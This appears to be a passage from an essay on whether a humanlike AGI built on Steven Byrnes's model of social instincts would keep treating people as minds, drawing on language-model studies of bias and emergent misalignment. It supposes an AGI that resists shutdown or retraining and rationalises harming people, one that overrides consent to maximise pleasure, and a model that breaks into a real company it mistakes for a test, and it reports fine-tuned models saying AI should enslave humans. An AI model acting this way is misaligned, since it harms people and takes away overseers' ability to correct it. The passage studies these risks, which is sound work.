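Extreme power could also weaken Approval Reward, which restrains people partly because others might find out and disapprove. Byrnes has wavered on whether this restraint would survive in an AGI that nobody could catch or shame. He notes that people also take private pride in honesty, and that Lee Kuan Yew, in his view, stayed sane and humble through three decades of power in Singapore. He concludes that such motives can withstand extreme power, but only in certain kinds of mind.

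An AGI that assigned tasks to a million workers by text message would combine a power gap with two other triggers. It would know the workers mainly through completion rates and typed replies, without the faces, voices and movements that human instincts respond to. It would still have to pay attention to their agency, because assigning work sensibly requires knowing what each person can do, but it could more easily miss their fatigue. Text-only contact is probably the easiest trigger to remove, because engineers already have software that detects faces and speech.

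An AGI with access to every hospital's records might have to attend to millions of suffering people at once, which no human has ever had to do. If each case were even slightly unpleasant to think about, the total could give the AGI a stronger motive to look away than any nurse has. But it might also be able to help far more people than a nurse can, and helping would relieve the displeasure too. The danger that it would look away is greatest where it could not help, or could help only by giving up something it wanted more.

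Conflict might begin if people tried to shut the AGI down or retrain it, and it came to see them as enemies. If it harmed them in response, it might look for an excuse, but only if, like the participants in David Glass's experiment, it had a good opinion of itself to protect. Approval Reward might give it that opinion, since it leads people to take pride in their own character. Engineers who copied Approval Reward into an AGI to restrain cruelty might therefore also give it a motive to rationalize harm.

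Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses a slow-motion video in which people hardly seem to move to explain why a fast digital civilization might have little regard for humans. He asks viewers to imagine AI systems that act 10 million times faster than people, so that people seem like plants or rocks to them. At that ratio, a one-second remark would last nearly four months for the system.

The figure in this comparison is the ratio of a transistor's speed to a brain cell's, and a whole mind would probably speed up by less. Some of Critch's readers thought a speedup of 100 times was more plausible, which would make the remark seem to last less than two minutes. An AGI that already knew people had minds would also not necessarily come to doubt it because they were slow. A woman who waits three weeks for each of her brother's letters does not conclude that he has stopped thinking. The AGI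 could do other work between a person's sentences, or play back a recording at whatever speed made the speaker seem lively. The more plausible risk is that it would find people tedious and stop paying attention to them.

### Two ways to argue that the system would be safe

In *Intro to brain like AGI safety 12 two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two kinds of argument that an AGI with human social instincts would do what its designers want. In the easy kind, the AGI is within the human range in every respect, so anything we observe about people also applies to it. The hard kind requires working out exactly how instincts and life experience combine to produce human moral intuitions, then choosing instincts and experiences that would produce a good character. Byrnes says this would take a whole textbook that nobody has written.

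Byrnes thinks the easy argument fails because an AGI will almost certainly be outside the human range in some respects. It is unlikely to grow up in a human body among other people. Neuroscientists probably won't reconstruct the relevant circuits completely, and he suggests that a realistic hope might be to understand the 20% that accounts for 80% of human social behavior. Designers could also give the system ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a human brain. Byrnes doesn't know whether this would change its motives. He sees no obvious connection between intelligence and kindness in people, and even if there were one, he would hesitate to assume that it held far beyond the human range.

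A single difference between a humanlike AGI and humans can defeat the easy argument that its sympathy would work as ours does. Suppose engineers copied every human instinct perfectly, but the AGI thought a thousand times faster than we do. No human has ever thought that fast, so we could not infer from human behavior how its sympathy would work. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not be very reassuring, because some humans have kept slaves.

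Raising the AGI in a loving family would not be enough either. Byrnes points out that people have lovingly raised wolves and chimpanzees and been mauled by them. Upbringing can only work with the instincts already there. Even an AGI with the right instincts would keep learning after childhood and tend to settle into whatever behavior suited its circumstances. If it had unchecked power over people, a kind childhood might make little difference. Byrnes still thinks childhood is worth planning, partly because an AGI might alter its own code early on and make its first desires permanent.

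Designers, unlike parents, could edit the AGI's instincts. Byrnes believes that the circuit behind compassion for friends can be separated from the one behind schadenfreude and picking fights. If so, engineers could weaken the second, perhaps to nothing, and strengthen the first, perhaps beyond human levels. This is in some tension with his theory that a single circuit produces all four kinds of social reward, although a programmer could presumably keep the response to friends and delete the response to enemies. Byrnes expects side effects and possible workarounds, and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". He also warns that some kind and unkind instincts may be impossible to separate.

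Byrnes's own theory suggests some possible side effects of stronger sympathy. If sympathy outweighed every other motive, an AGI might maximize pleasure regardless of what people wanted, and Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Such a system would recognize that people can feel but deny that their consent matters. Stronger sympathy would also make suffering more unpleasant to think about, so the AGI would have a stronger motive to avoid thinking about suffering it could not relieve.

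*Social drives 1* points out that people can manipulate a sympathetic person by showing distress, real or pretended. A third side effect is that an AGI that often encountered this might learn to treat human distress as a trick, as overseers did when they dismissed sickness as shamming.

Byrnes thinks examining the system's internal workings and testing it in isolation would provide more evidence, but he doubts this would be enough. Even a good design might not last, since he expects competition to favor ruthless and selfish AGIs over generous ones.

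### Evidence from current language models

Current language models provide only weak evidence about a humanlike AGI. They learn largely by predicting text, and their designers have not built in the circuits that Byrnes describes. If a model expresses contempt for a group, it may be reproducing what people have written. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences such as "We are…". Nearly all the models with only basic training on text favored the ingroup and disparaged outgroups, as did some of those with further training. An AGI that learned from human writing could absorb such attitudes too, whatever instincts it had.

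The best-known finding about bias against humans in general is that language models tend to prefer descriptions written by models to those written by people. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. When GPT-4 had written the product descriptions, the models chose its version 89% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78% and 61%) and films (70% and 58%). Laurito and colleagues call this an implicit "antihuman" bias and warn that it could put people at a disadvantage if businesses let models make decisions.

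The human comparison used only 13 research assistants, and the models are old by the standards of 2026. The descriptions also had no author labels. Yu (2025) objected in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the preference may therefore not come from recognizing an AI author.

A later analysis supports this doubt. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the original data to test whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. The difference was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the study would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. The models seem to prefer the same kind of prose. This preference could still harm people who write their own advertisements, but it need not involve denying their minds, just as an employer can prefer typed applications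 without denying the minds of applicants who write by hand.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) infers what models value from their choices between possible outcomes, and reports that these choices give some human lives more weight than others. If the unequal weighting reflects something stable, it is a failure to give people equal moral standing, but a model could produce it without representing anyone as less able to think or feel. A model's hypothetical choices may also differ from what it would do when carrying out a task.

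In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained models further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code. Some of the models then expressed contempt for humans in unrelated conversations, for example by saying that AI should enslave them. The result is a warning to anyone who plans to edit an AGI's instincts, since a small change in training had broad effects. But it is poor evidence that the models denied human minds, because they may have been imitating villains from their training text, and a villain who wants to enslave people usually knows that they can think and suffer.

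Newer work on animals suggests how a model could disregard a victim without contempt. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), ten advanced models handled travel requests for which the closest match was an option harmful to animals. Nine chose harmless options significantly less often than chance would predict. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 chose them only 19% of the time, while the best performer, Claude Opus 4.8, was at about chance level with 65%. The paper's explanation is that models focused on completing the task tend to choose whatever best fits the request. This resembles an overseer who thinks only about his ledger. But the harmful option was designed to be the best match, so the choices do not show what the models would have said about a bull's capacity to feel pain.

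A model could also do harm because it doubts that its targets are real. Suppose engineers tell a model that it is in a simulated security test, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. If the model ignores signs that its surroundings are real, it might break into a real company's computers.

A model that wrongly treats a company as part of an exercise has no reason to consider the people who work there. The model is mistaken about whether these people exist, not about what they can think or feel, so this would not be a case of denying minds. A humanlike AGI could make the same mistake with its sympathy intact, since Sympathy Reward would not respond to people the AGI believed did not exist.
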